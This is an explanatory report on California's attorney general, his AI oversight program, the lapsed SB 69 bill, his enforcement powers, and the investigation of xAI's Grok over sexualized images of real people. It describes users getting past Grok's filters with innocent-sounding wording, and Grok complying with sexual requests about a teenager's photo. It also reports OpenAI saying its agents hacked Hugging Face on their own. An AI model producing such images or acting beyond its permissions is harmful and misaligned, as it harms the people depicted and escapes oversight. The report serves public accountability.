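# California's attorney general, his AI oversight program and the investigation of xAI's Grok

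## The February 2026 interview and the attorney general's powers

Rob Bonta has been attorney general of California since 2021. He heads the state's Department of Justice and can investigate companies and sue them in the name of the people of California. On 17 February 2026, he and William Tong, the attorney general of Connecticut, gave a joint interview about artificial intelligence in San Francisco. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Reuters, 2026) led with Bonta's news that he was building an AI program inside his office and investigating xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexually explicit images of people who had not consented to them.

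xAI develops Grok, a chatbot that also generates and edits images, and that people can use through Musk's social network, X. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, and by November the business went by the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. California's dealings with it began under the older name.

The dispute involves two kinds of image that the law treats differently. A nonconsensual intimate image (NCII) is a nude or sexual image of a real person, genuine or generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a person under 18, regardless of consent. In California, an image can be CSAM even if it was made without a camera. In a January letter to xAI, which the California Attorney General's Office (2026) summarized in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, Bonta demanded an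 end to AI-generated images of anyone who is, or appears to be, under 18 and engaging in or simulating sexual conduct. News stories mostly use the looser word "sexualized," which also covers a photograph of a clothed woman that a user has edited to put her in a bikini. Such a picture may be neither NCII nor CSAM.

### What Bonta said, and what others added

Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its in-house expertise through what he called the "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program." Reuters gives no staff numbers, budget or starting date for the program.

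Bonta said his office had moved quickly in January to send xAI the letter and was now seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. The two sides were still talking. He accused the company of deflecting responsibility and of still letting paying subscribers generate some sexualized content. He added that stopping now "doesn't mean you get a pass on what you did." The story does not report any test of Grok to support his allegation about subscribers.

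Bonta also called it unacceptable for chatbots to hold sexually explicit conversations with young people or to tell them how to kill themselves. He said the state had told OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, of its "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products. His office had helped oversee the company's restructuring in 2025. The agency did not report any threat by Bonta to sue OpenAI. He warned against giving Congress exclusive authority to regulate AI, because it had already deadlocked on data protection and AI. Tong said harm from AI and social media was becoming a bigger consumer protection battle than opioids.

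Some of the Reuters story comes from the reporters rather than from Bonta. They noted that xAI had not answered a request for comment. They also reported that xAI said in January that it had added measures to reject requests for sexualized images of real people, and that it blocked such images in places where they are illegal. They mentioned a pending bill, SB 69, that would require the attorney general's office to build AI expertise. The reporters also described California as embracing a role as AI watchdog, and the headline used the word "unit" for what Bonta called a "program".

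Commentators soon added details about the program that are not in the interview. Ho (2026), in a blog post the next day, called it "an enforcement unit with investigators, legal staff, and subpoena power." Another blog, Dear Hueman, described "a permanent prosecutorial unit" with the xAI case as its first investigation. The xAI investigation was already about five weeks old by then, and Bonta did not say that the program was running it. The mention of subpoena power is also misleading, because the attorney general already had that power and can delegate it to any officer of his department he authorizes to investigate. A new program would not need its own grant of subpoena power and would not expand his.

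### An elected law officer

California's voters elect their attorney general, whereas the president appoints the federal one. Article V of the state constitution, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, makes the attorney general "the chief law officer of the State", with a duty to see that its laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced". The attorney general supervises every district attorney and sheriff in California. If a county is not adequately enforcing a state law, the attorney general must prosecute violations there. This authority is subject to the governor's powers, but the governor appoints an attorney general only to fill a vacancy.

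Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Bonta to fill a vacancy in April 2021, and Bonta won a full term in 2022, according to the California Budget Center's *California State Constitutional Offices Defined*. He won again on 3 November 2026. *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (Daily Bruin, 2026) reported that the Associated Press had called the race, with Bonta at 63.6 percent in the early count and his Republican opponent, Michael Gates, at 36.4 percent. Gates had briefly served in the US Department of Justice under the current Trump administration, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates*. Bonta's new term starts in January 2027 and will be his last, because Californians may elect the same person attorney general only twice. He opened the Grok investigation and, unless he leaves office early, will also decide how it ends.

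The attorney general runs a large department. At a March 2023 legislative hearing, transcribed by CalMatters as *Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 4 on State Administration* (2023), Chris Ryan of the Department of Justice said it had over 5,600 staff and a proposed budget of $1.2 billion. About 60 percent of that came from special funds, which draw partly on enforcement actions and settlements. His colleague Thomas Patterson said the attorney general has broad discretion over which cases to bring and how to organize the department, and general authority to file civil suits to protect public rights. Patterson had reason to describe these powers generously, because his department was asking the legislators for money. Still, the constitution's wording supports his main point, and this discretion is why Bonta could start an AI program without waiting for a bill.

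It also explains how he could pursue xAI without a statute written for chatbots. California's laws on consumer protection, sexual images and child abuse apply to a company whatever technology it uses. But the state must persuade a judge that the new conduct falls under existing legal categories.

### From inquiry to judgment

An enforcement case usually begins with an inquiry. *Government Code section 11180* (Public.Law) allows the head of any state department to investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court*, Chief Justice Gibson (1961) followed the US Supreme Court in comparing an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or to assure itself that nobody is violating it. Opening an inquiry does not oblige the company to do anything, although announcing it creates publicity. When Bonta announced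 the xAI investigation on 14 January, he urged the company in the same statement to act immediately, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

A cease-and-desist letter turns that kind of urging into a formal demand to stop conduct that the attorney general considers illegal. xAI received its letter two days later and had five days to confirm what it was doing. Such a letter puts the company on notice, which makes it hard to claim ignorance later, but it is not a court order, and the state still has to prove that the conduct broke the law.

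The attorney general's first tool for compelling evidence is the investigative subpoena, which he can issue before he has filed a suit or accused anyone. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11181* lets him demand witnesses, testimony, papers, accounts and "tangible things", and put written questions. From an AI company, he could demand internal messages about a product launch or records of what its filters blocked. A subpoena cannot make the company change its product or pay a penalty.

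The attorney general needs a court order to enforce a subpoena. If the recipient refuses to comply, he can petition for one under *California § 11187*, as published by Counsel Stack. The judge first orders the recipient to explain the refusal and then, if the subpoena was proper, orders compliance. The recipient faces punishment for contempt only for defying that second order.

*Brovelli* followed this sequence. In December 1960 the attorney general's office was investigating whether makers of concrete blocks had broken state competition laws, and subpoenaed documents from a manufacturer named Rocklite. Rocklite did not produce them and ignored two court orders. A judge fined the company $500 and ordered four of its officers to jail until it complied. The California Supreme Court threw out the contempt finding because the papers the state handed to Rocklite's employees lacked the legally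 required notice that they were receiving them on the corporation's behalf. But the court upheld the subpoena power, and Gibson set loose limits on it. The agency must have authority to make the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. A corporation cannot withhold its records by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination.

Investigators can share the evidence they gather this way with prosecutors in other states or the federal government, which matters when several states are looking into one company. *Opinion No. 09-902* (Harris and Nolan, 2011), an official opinion from the attorney general's office under Kamala Harris, quotes the provision that allows this. The prosecutors must be responsible for investigating the same unlawful activity, and they must agree to keep the evidence as confidential as the law requires.

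A lawsuit puts the dispute before a judge, requires the company to respond, and lets both sides obtain evidence from each other. Filing a complaint does not by itself stop the conduct. For that, the state must persuade the court to issue an injunction, which orders a party to do something or stop doing it. The attorney general does not have to take the earlier steps in order, and the pace varies widely. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents in which its AI agents had acted out of control. Bonta's office had announced only two months earlier that it was investigating one of them, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

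The state gets most of what it wants from a company at the end of a case, through a judgment or a settlement. A judgment can impose penalties and binding orders, but only after the state has proved its case, and the company can appeal. A settlement is quicker and can include promises that a court might not have ordered. But the company has to agree to every term, and it may do so without admitting that it broke the law.

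### The Unfair Competition Law

A California case against an AI company would most likely be brought under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which starts at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. Despite its name, the UCL is mainly a consumer protection law, and the state does not have to show that any competitor was harmed. It covers business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". A practice has to meet only one of these three criteria, which lawyers call prongs, to violate the law.

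Under the UCL's "unlawful" prong, a business practice that violates another law also counts as unfair competition, and the state can sue over it under the UCL. The other law can be a local one. Harris and Nolan, for example, were answering a question about UCL suits based on county ordinances. In the Grok matter, Bonta's letter cited the UCL, Civil Code section 1708.86, which deals with digitally created sexual images of people who did not consent, and Penal Code provisions that cover CSAM. Each violation of those Civil Code or Penal Code provisions in the course of xAI's business could support a UCL claim, but without one the state would have no basis for a claim under the "unlawful" prong.

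The state could then turn to the "unfair" and "fraudulent" prongs. A practice can be unfair even if no specific statute forbids it, which makes this prong flexible. Its outcome is also hard to predict because courts have not settled on one test for consumer cases. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state need not prove intent. A clear example would be a company advertising a safeguard it knew was missing.

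The law's remedies are narrower than its prohibition. Courts can issue injunctions and order restitution, which returns money or property to those who lost it, but they cannot award damages under this law for distress or a ruined reputation. A private person can sue only after losing money or property, which excludes many victims of fake sexual images. The attorney general can sue without showing such a loss. Public prosecutors can also obtain civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, according to *California § 17206*, as published by Counsel Stack.

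The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it treated each of 10,000 images as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million, but the figure could be far lower if it counted by user or by day. In its complaint in *People v. Hyundai*, the California Attorney General's Office describes the penalties as mandatory, but $2,500 is the maximum per violation and a judge can set less. The statute applies to anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. The words "has engaged" give legal backing to Bonta's remark that xAI would not get a pass for the past. Even if Grok had stopped producing the images entirely, the state could seek penalties for those it had already made.

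### Timeline, December 2025 to December 2026

- Late December 2025: Grok users produce large numbers of sexualized images of real people, the California Attorney General's Office later says.
- 14 January 2026: Bonta announces an investigation of xAI.
- 16 January 2026: Bonta sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter.
- February 2026: SpaceX buys xAI.
- 17 February 2026: Bonta and Tong give their interview to Reuters.
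- June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT.
- July 2026: OpenAI says that its technology, acting on its own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face.
- September 2026: Bonta's office says that it is investigating the Hugging Face incident.
- 3 November 2026: Bonta wins a second full term.
- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.
- 23 November 2026: Oregon and Virginia sue Musk's companies over Grok, as Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.
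- Early December 2026: California's own Grok investigation has no publicly known outcome.

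## The AI oversight program and the bill that would have required it

In describing the program to Reuters, Bonta spoke only of "beefing up" expertise and did not mention staff, money or new powers. The program's name suggests a broader role because it includes "regulation", which usually means writing rules for an industry. An attorney general can write such rules only where a statute lets him.

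The Criterion AI, a firm that sells expert-witness services, wrote that Bonta was "standing up a dedicated enforcement unit" but treated subpoenas as a tool the office already had. Some other enthusiastic bloggers thought the program brought subpoena power with it. Ordinary sections of the office use the investigative law that authorizes subpoenas. In a 2026 job notice for its Police Practices Section, the California Department of Justice (the formal name of the attorney general's office) listed investigations under Government Code section 11180 and the provisions after it among the section's work. Lawyers assigned to AI could conduct investigations under the same law.

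### From legal advisories to SB 69

On 13 January 2025, a year before the interview, Bonta issued two legal advisories on AI, one for health care and one for other businesses. He reminded businesses that existing state laws, such as those against discrimination, could apply to their use of AI, and pointed to new AI laws that had taken effect on 1 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025). An advisory gives the attorney general's reading of businesses' existing duties and creates no new ones. Bonta said at the time that California "is not the wild west", and 22 months later his office used the phrase in the title of its announcement that it was suing OpenAI, the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

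The argument for SB 69 was that proving an AI company broke an existing law takes someone who understands the technology. According to *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, AI was changing faster than legislators could write laws, so the attorney general would have to apply existing laws to unfamiliar systems, which "may demand significant subject matter expertise". The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, claimed that state institutions "lack the capacity and expertise" to fully understand AI.

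When the Senate passed SB 69 by 35 votes to 0 in May 2025, the bill dealt with Clean Cars 4 All, a state program that helps people replace heavily polluting cars. McNerney turned it into an AI bill on 23 June, after it had reached the Assembly, by replacing the whole text. The 35–0 vote still appears at the top of the Assembly committee's analysis, but it isn't evidence that senators supported an AI program, because they never voted on one. Three organizations are listed as supporters, but one of them, the California Electric Transportation Coalition, may well have signed up for the bill about cars. The committee reproduced only one supporter's argument, that of Transparency Coalition.ai. Nobody registered opposition.

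The new text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence program* (2025), would have required the attorney general to put a team or office in charge of legal and policy questions about AI, and to recruit or train legal and technical staff with specialized knowledge of AI, machine learning and automated decision systems. It also called for him to work with universities, civil rights organizations, technical experts and other state agencies such as the Department of Technology. By 1 July 2027, and every year after, he would have sent the legislature a public report on the department's work under the law, developments in AI law and policy, and any further safeguards he recommended.

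The bill's requirements were loose. It set no minimum number of staff, and the words "recruiting or training" would have let the office train its existing lawyers instead of hiring engineers. It included no new investigative powers, penalties or funding. The annual report was probably the firmest requirement, and it would have answered most of the questions Bonta left open in his interview.

### Twenty-eight positions

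The attorney general's office told legislators that it would need 28 positions for the program, at a cost of $3.8 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $7 million a year after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). The positions would have gone to the divisions for public rights and criminal law, the general counsel's office and operations. The money would also have paid for outside consultants to advise and train the AI staff. The office said it could not implement the bill without a new appropriation.

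The estimated $7 million, which includes consultants, works out to $250,000 for each of the 28 positions. That is small beside the governor's proposal for the whole department, which the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) puts at $1.3 billion and 6,093 positions. The AI staff would have made up less than half of one percent of the workforce. But such an estimate is also a request for money, so a department has little reason to make it low. A more modest program could have met the bill's loose terms for less.

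Two policy committees approved SB 69, Privacy and Consumer Protection by 14–0 on 8 July 2025 and Judiciary by 12–0 a week later. The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills cost. On 20 August the committee placed it on the suspense file, a list of costly bills that wait for a single hearing, where members decide which can go forward. At that hearing, on 29 August, the committee blocked the bill from advancing. LegiScan's *CA SB69* lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when the two-year session ended in 2026.

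The committee gave no reason in that record. The most likely reason was cost, since the bill had passed two committees unanimously and had no registered opponents. SB 69 would have been an ongoing commitment, and the Legislative Analyst's Office warned in February 2026 that deficits over several years left the state with "no capacity for new ongoing commitments".

The bill that Reuters described that month as under consideration was almost certainly SB 69. The reporters did not name it, but their description follows the official summary almost word for word. "Under consideration" overstated the bill's progress. CalMatters' *SB 69* lists it as "In Progress", but the Appropriations Committee had taken no action on it since August 2025.

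AB 1806, a separate bill, has nothing to do with AI. It concerns the investigation of shootings and other uses of force, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 1806*, and BillTrack50 describes the February version as aimed at killings of civilians by federal immigration agents. A reader could easily mistake it for SB 69 because its title is only "Department of Justice" and, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1806*, it would add a section to the Government Code numbered just before the one SB 69 proposed. Legislators introduced AB 1806 a week before the interview, and it reached the governor on 3 September 2026.

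Bonta announced the program less than six months after the Appropriations Committee shelved a bill with much the same purpose. No law required the program at the time, and none was about to pass. His office had said it could not afford to carry out the bill. The announcement is consistent with that position if the program is smaller than the one in the estimate, or if it uses staff the office already has or is hiring for other reasons.

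### Looking for the program

The best evidence on this is in the state budget plans. For 2026–27 the governor proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the attorney general's office to implement SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models. He proposed another four positions and $1.2 million to enforce the California AI Transparency Act, which concerns the labeling of AI-generated content. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May recommended approving both, as did the California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan*. If the final budget matched the two houses' plans, the office gained 12 positions for AI work, fewer than half of the 28 it had wanted for SB 69.

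None of this money was for the program itself. The governor made both requests in his January budget, before the interview, and tied each to a particular statute. Two regular rounds of budget changes followed the interview, the finance letters in April and the governor's revision in May. The May revision added money for the attorney general, including $14.3 million for antitrust cases, but none of the 24 items for his office in the Assembly's plan is for an AI oversight program.

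The office also has less of its own money in reserve. Penalties from cases under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's false advertising law go into a special fund, which the attorney general can spend on more consumer protection work. According to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 5 March, the state had borrowed $280 million from the fund over two years to support general spending. Budget officials expected the balance to fall from $216 million at the end of 2024–25 to $1.9 million two years later, and the loans were due back around 2027–28. The four positions for the AI Transparency Act depend on this fund. Bonta could win large penalties from an AI company and eventually spend them on AI enforcement, but he would have to pay for the investigation first.

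Job notices provide similar evidence. Three weeks after the interview, the California Department of Justice (2026) advertised for "technology lawyers" to work on "cutting-edge investigations". The jobs were in the existing Consumer Protection Section, which listed AI among its subjects, along with student lending and housing. The notice was for experienced lawyers, not engineers, and did not mention the program. In August the office circulated *Current DAG Vacancies* (California Department of Justice, 2026), which listed 19 openings for legal staff, none of them in an AI section. The list is weaker evidence than the budget because it would not have included technical jobs or a section that had already filled its posts.

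The office did become more active. In September 2026 it served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions that the office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. The lawsuit followed in November. So the office has enough people to take on a leading AI company, but it has not said publicly whether they work for the program, the Consumer Protection Section or an outside firm. In his message at the top of the California Department of Justice's *Read the California DOJ Weekly Newsletter* (2026), Bonta wrote about the suit and what "my office" would do when companies broke the law, but he did not mention the program.

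By early December 2026, no director, staff list, budget or launch date for the program had become public. It may be a team that Bonta has chosen not to describe. But judging by the budget and the job notices, it is more likely a name for work that existing sections do, with some extra lawyers, than the new unit reported in headlines.

### Testing a safeguard

Bonta's request to xAI shows why lawyers alone may not be enough. He wanted confirmation that Grok had stopped producing sexualized images of real people, and xAI had said it had added measures to reject requests for them. A lawyer could type in requests and save the replies. But even if Grok refused every one, that would not prove it had stopped, because image generators work partly by chance, and a request that fails once may succeed on the next try.

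If a filter lets through 3 percent of forbidden requests, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). So 100 refusals in a row cannot comfortably rule out a 3 percent failure rate, which would mean 3,000 images a day on a service that received 100,000 such requests daily.

To test Grok seriously, testers would first have to decide what counts as a failure, including whether a bikini edit counts as well as a nude. They would need photographs of adults who have agreed to take part, and requests in many wordings, including the evasive ones that real users try. They should repeat the requests with free and paid accounts, both inside Grok and through X, since a company can filter one route and leave another open. xAI said that it blocked the images in places where they were illegal, so the testers would also have to compare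 connections from inside and outside California. They should record the date of every attempt, because a company can change its filter quickly. For images of children, investigators would do better to examine the company's records than to experiment, because making such an image can itself be a crime.

A test in February also can't show what the filter did in December. The office needs the company's logs for that, and it has to know what to ask for. An engineer might think to demand the history of changes to the filter, or the requests that the software flagged as risky and then allowed. Later, somebody has to explain the results to a judge and defend them against the people who built the system.

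The technical expert need not be a state employee. To pursue illegal online gambling, the office requested $1.1 million a year for two lawyers, a legal secretary and outside experts, including software consultants. It planned to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. An AI team set up this way would be cheap and could hire a different specialist for each case. The Criterion AI, which sells the services of such experts, expects enforcement to create demand for them. But a consultant tends to arrive after the lawyers have chosen the case. An engineer on the staff could help them decide which complaints deserve an investigation, and could tell them during negotiations when a company's technical answer makes no sense.

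### A prosecutor's office or a specialist regulator

Whether the state should put its AI experts in a prosecutor's office is a separate question. The practical argument for doing so is that the office already exists and has the power to act. A complaint about an AI product could fall to its consumer protection, civil rights, antitrust or cybercrime section, and one group of engineers could serve them all. Transparency Coalition.ai warned that without internal expertise the office risked "falling behind the private sector" and losing its ability to hold AI systems to account. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, a response to the Federal Communications Commission, also argues that state authorities are "often the first to receive consumer complaints" and can react quickly. That argument favors states over the federal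 government, but it also partly supports placing the experts with prosecutors rather than regulators, because the people who read the complaints about Grok work for the official who can subpoena its maker.

Prosecutors mostly act after harm has occurred. They work case by case, and a settlement binds only the company that signs it. Their priorities also depend on one elected official. Bonta created the program by his own decision, and his successor could end it the same way. SB 69 would have made the program harder to end, which is perhaps the best argument for requiring a program that Bonta was willing to run anyway.

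A specialist regulator could set rules in advance, inspect companies routinely and build up knowledge between scandals. It might also have steadier funding. The Legislative Analyst's Office says, in a discussion of gun enforcement, that California usually pays for regulating an industry with fees on that industry. The Department of Consumer Affairs, which oversees professions such as medicine and accounting, expected to cover its entire $757 million budget for 2026–27 from fees. The main account for gun regulation also relies on fees, yet the office expected it to run out of money in 2026–27 unless the state intervened. AI companies hold no general state license to which California could attach a fee. Legislators would have to create the agency, its powers and its income by statute, and in 2025 they did not provide $7 million a year for a team inside an existing department.

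Under SB 53, developers of the most advanced models report critical safety incidents and send confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. The governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for that work. The attorney general enforces the law. The arrangement poorly suits Grok's images, which hurt individual people without threatening a catastrophe. Complaints about them go to the attorney general under older laws, and his lawyers have to rely on whatever technical help they have managed to find.

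## How Grok produced sexualized images of real people, and how many

Grok had been generating pictures for well over a year when Bonta opened his investigation. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which questioned xAI and X Corp., the company that runs X, published the most detailed public history of the feature in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). According to that report, X users first got an image generator in August 2024, built on another company's model, and xAI switched to its own model that December. In March 2025 xAI let people request pictures from @Grok, Grok's account on X, and about a month later it let them ask the account to edit existing pictures. In July it released Grok Imagine, a stronger model that was better at keeping a real person's face recognizable through an edit.

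Grok Imagine included a "spicy mode" that could generate adult content (Fortune, 2026). A coalition of fifteen groups asked officials to investigate the product as early as 15 August 2025. It was then part of a standalone app that had some barriers to using real photographs, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

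By December, people could use Grok's image tools through the chatbot inside X, through the separate Grok app and website, or by tagging @Grok in a conversation on X. The chatbot and the app kept a picture private unless the user shared it, but @Grok posted pictures in the conversation, where anyone who could read the thread could see them.

On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Clicking it took the user to the Grok website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X. The Canadian regulator found that the problem arose mainly through @Grok, which had been able to edit photographs since the spring, although many news reports treat the button as the start of the problem. The button probably contributed by showing people that editing was possible.

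On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. The increase suggests that Musk made the trend much bigger, though he did not start it, since xAI says it was already investigating sexual images on 28 December.

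### From a posted photo to a public reply

Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo on X just before midnight on New Year's Eve. It showed her in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw notifications that other users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini, according to a Reuters story published by Channel Africa, *Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women, minors*. She didn't think much of it because she assumed Grok would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X.

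A user only had to reply to a woman's post, tag @Grok and type the change they wanted. The software gave the photo and the text to an image model, which generated a new picture with the same face and a made-up body. @Grok then posted the result in the same thread, where people looking at the original photo could see it.

Most posts that tagged Grok were replies under other people's posts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover all kinds of mentions, including requests to check a fact or settle an argument. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images.

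Software for undressing people in photographs existed long before Grok was used for it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the older process in four steps. A user had to find a "nudify" app, website or specially trained model, obtain and upload a photo, generate the fake in private, and then distribute it somewhere else. Making these images was already becoming technically easier. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that newer models could learn to depict a specific person from as few as 20 photographs, and cites an audit of 20 websites that sold nudification as a service.

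@Grok needed only one photo to make a sexualized image of someone, and that photo was usually already on X. Until 8 January, this was free. The bigger change was probably that @Grok automatically published images requested in a public thread, while users of older apps could keep the results private. These requests also showed everyone reading the thread how to make such images.

### Where safeguards could have stopped it

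A developer can first intervene in training, by leaving sexual pictures out of the training data or by training the finished model further to avoid them. In *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), researchers tested Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older open model, on 4,703 prompts that other researchers had designed to draw out inappropriate content. A detector found 646 nude body parts in the resulting pictures before further training and 15 after it. But the experiment tested pictures generated from text, not edits of real photographs, and it measured nudity rather than sexualization. A company that offers an adult mode also can't remove nudity from its model altogether, so it has to depend more on later checks.

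The next check is a filter on requests. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it already had software screening both requests and generated images, including for words such as "child". Users got around it with innocent-sounding words. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm suing xAI, alleges that xAI's standing instructions required Grok to assume "good intent" when users wrote "teenage" or "girl". Even a good word filter would struggle, because the same request to change an outfit may be harmless for a cartoon and abusive for a stranger's photograph. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the original picture, the request and the result together before publishing the result.

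Software can also examine the finished picture. A nudity detector may catch a naked body but let through one in a bikini. xAI also used lists of digital fingerprints to find copies of child abuse images that investigators had already catalogued, but a newly generated picture will not normally match anything on such a list. No detector can determine whether the person depicted agreed to the picture, and xAI and X Corp. told the regulator that they had no process for obtaining that consent.

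xAI also limited how many requests people could make without logging in, reasoning that abusers would then leave a traceable account. In its privacy assessment, the company rated the occasional sexual deepfake (a realistic fake of a real person) as a "low" risk and did not consider what would happen if large numbers of users made them. It never assessed @Grok separately, arguing that the account was only another way to reach existing services. The regulator disagreed because @Grok shared its pictures with everyone in the thread. That seems right, since publishing the pictures made @Grok more dangerous than the private chatbot.

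The last safeguard is removing images after they are published. When Bouchaud checked in early January, most of the material was still available on X. Some removed images remained accessible to anyone with their direct web address, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

xAI later put the blame on users. In a November statement in Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, the company said they had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards." Some clearly did. But Bouchaud documented @Grok complying with openly sexual requests about a photo that a teenager had apparently posted of herself. Those users hadn't needed a trick. By xAI's own account it knew of the problem on 28 December, yet it took until 8 January to bring in new technical measures and limit @Grok's image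 generation to paying users.

### Counting the images

Nobody outside the company knows how many sexualized images Grok made in total. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images from its standalone app and website. Outsiders have therefore counted the pictures that @Grok posted publicly on X.

The earliest counts covered very short periods. Reuters reporters counted 102 attempts to use Grok to put people in bikinis in ten minutes at midday on 2 January, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). They counted requests, not finished pictures, and ten minutes at midday can't represent a whole day. A few days later Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, tracked @Grok for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated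 Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That comes to about 160,000 in the day. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gave 6,700 as the total for the whole day, which is 24 times too low.

The most widely quoted estimate, about three million images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It differs from the other large counts in both what it included and the dates it covered.

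| Count | Period | Material examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | A photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing; or sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million |
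| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | An explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

CCDH estimated the three million figure from a sample of 20,000 images, which it classified with the help of an AI tool. It found that 12,995 of them, or 64.975 percent, were sexualized, according to figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH then applied that share to every image @Grok had posted in those 11 days. The published results imply a total of about 4.62 million images, or about 231 for each one in the sample, so the calculation is 0.64975 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million.

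CCDH used the same method to estimate the number of sexualized images of apparent children. It found 101 in the sample, and 101 × 231 is a little over 23,000.

If the sample was random, the estimate of three million has a margin of sampling error of only about 30,000 in either direction (at 95 percent confidence). The estimate for children is much less certain because it is based on so few pictures, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for mistakes by the AI tool. A CCDH spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Manual review should have caught some errors, but people can also misjudge a picture.

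Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They reached 1.8 million by taking 41 percent of 4.4 million, which assumes that the share from 1 to 7 January also held on the two days for which they classified no images. Their result is much lower than CCDH's total because they counted only women. CCDH's figure for women was almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The two teams used different tools and got similar figures for women, which is good evidence that the public total ran into the millions, at least under a broad definition of "sexualized".

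Age is harder to judge because no team had birth dates, so all the figures for children depend on how old people looked. CCDH counted people who were "clearly under the age of 18", a standard that probably leaves out many older teenagers. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, and it put 2 percent of the people depicted at 18 or younger. That group includes children in ordinary clothes as well as 18-year-olds, who are adults. Bouchaud checked those pictures by hand and found 30 that showed young girls or women in minimal attire.

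Thirty images in 20,000 is 0.15 percent, less than a third of CCDH's rate. Applied to CCDH's total for all images, that rate would give about 7,000 images of children instead of 23,000. The difference shows how much the count can depend on the sample and on who judges the images, but 7,000 is not a competing estimate, because Bouchaud did not make that calculation and most of the sample dates from before the surge. Conger and colleagues gave no separate figure for children.

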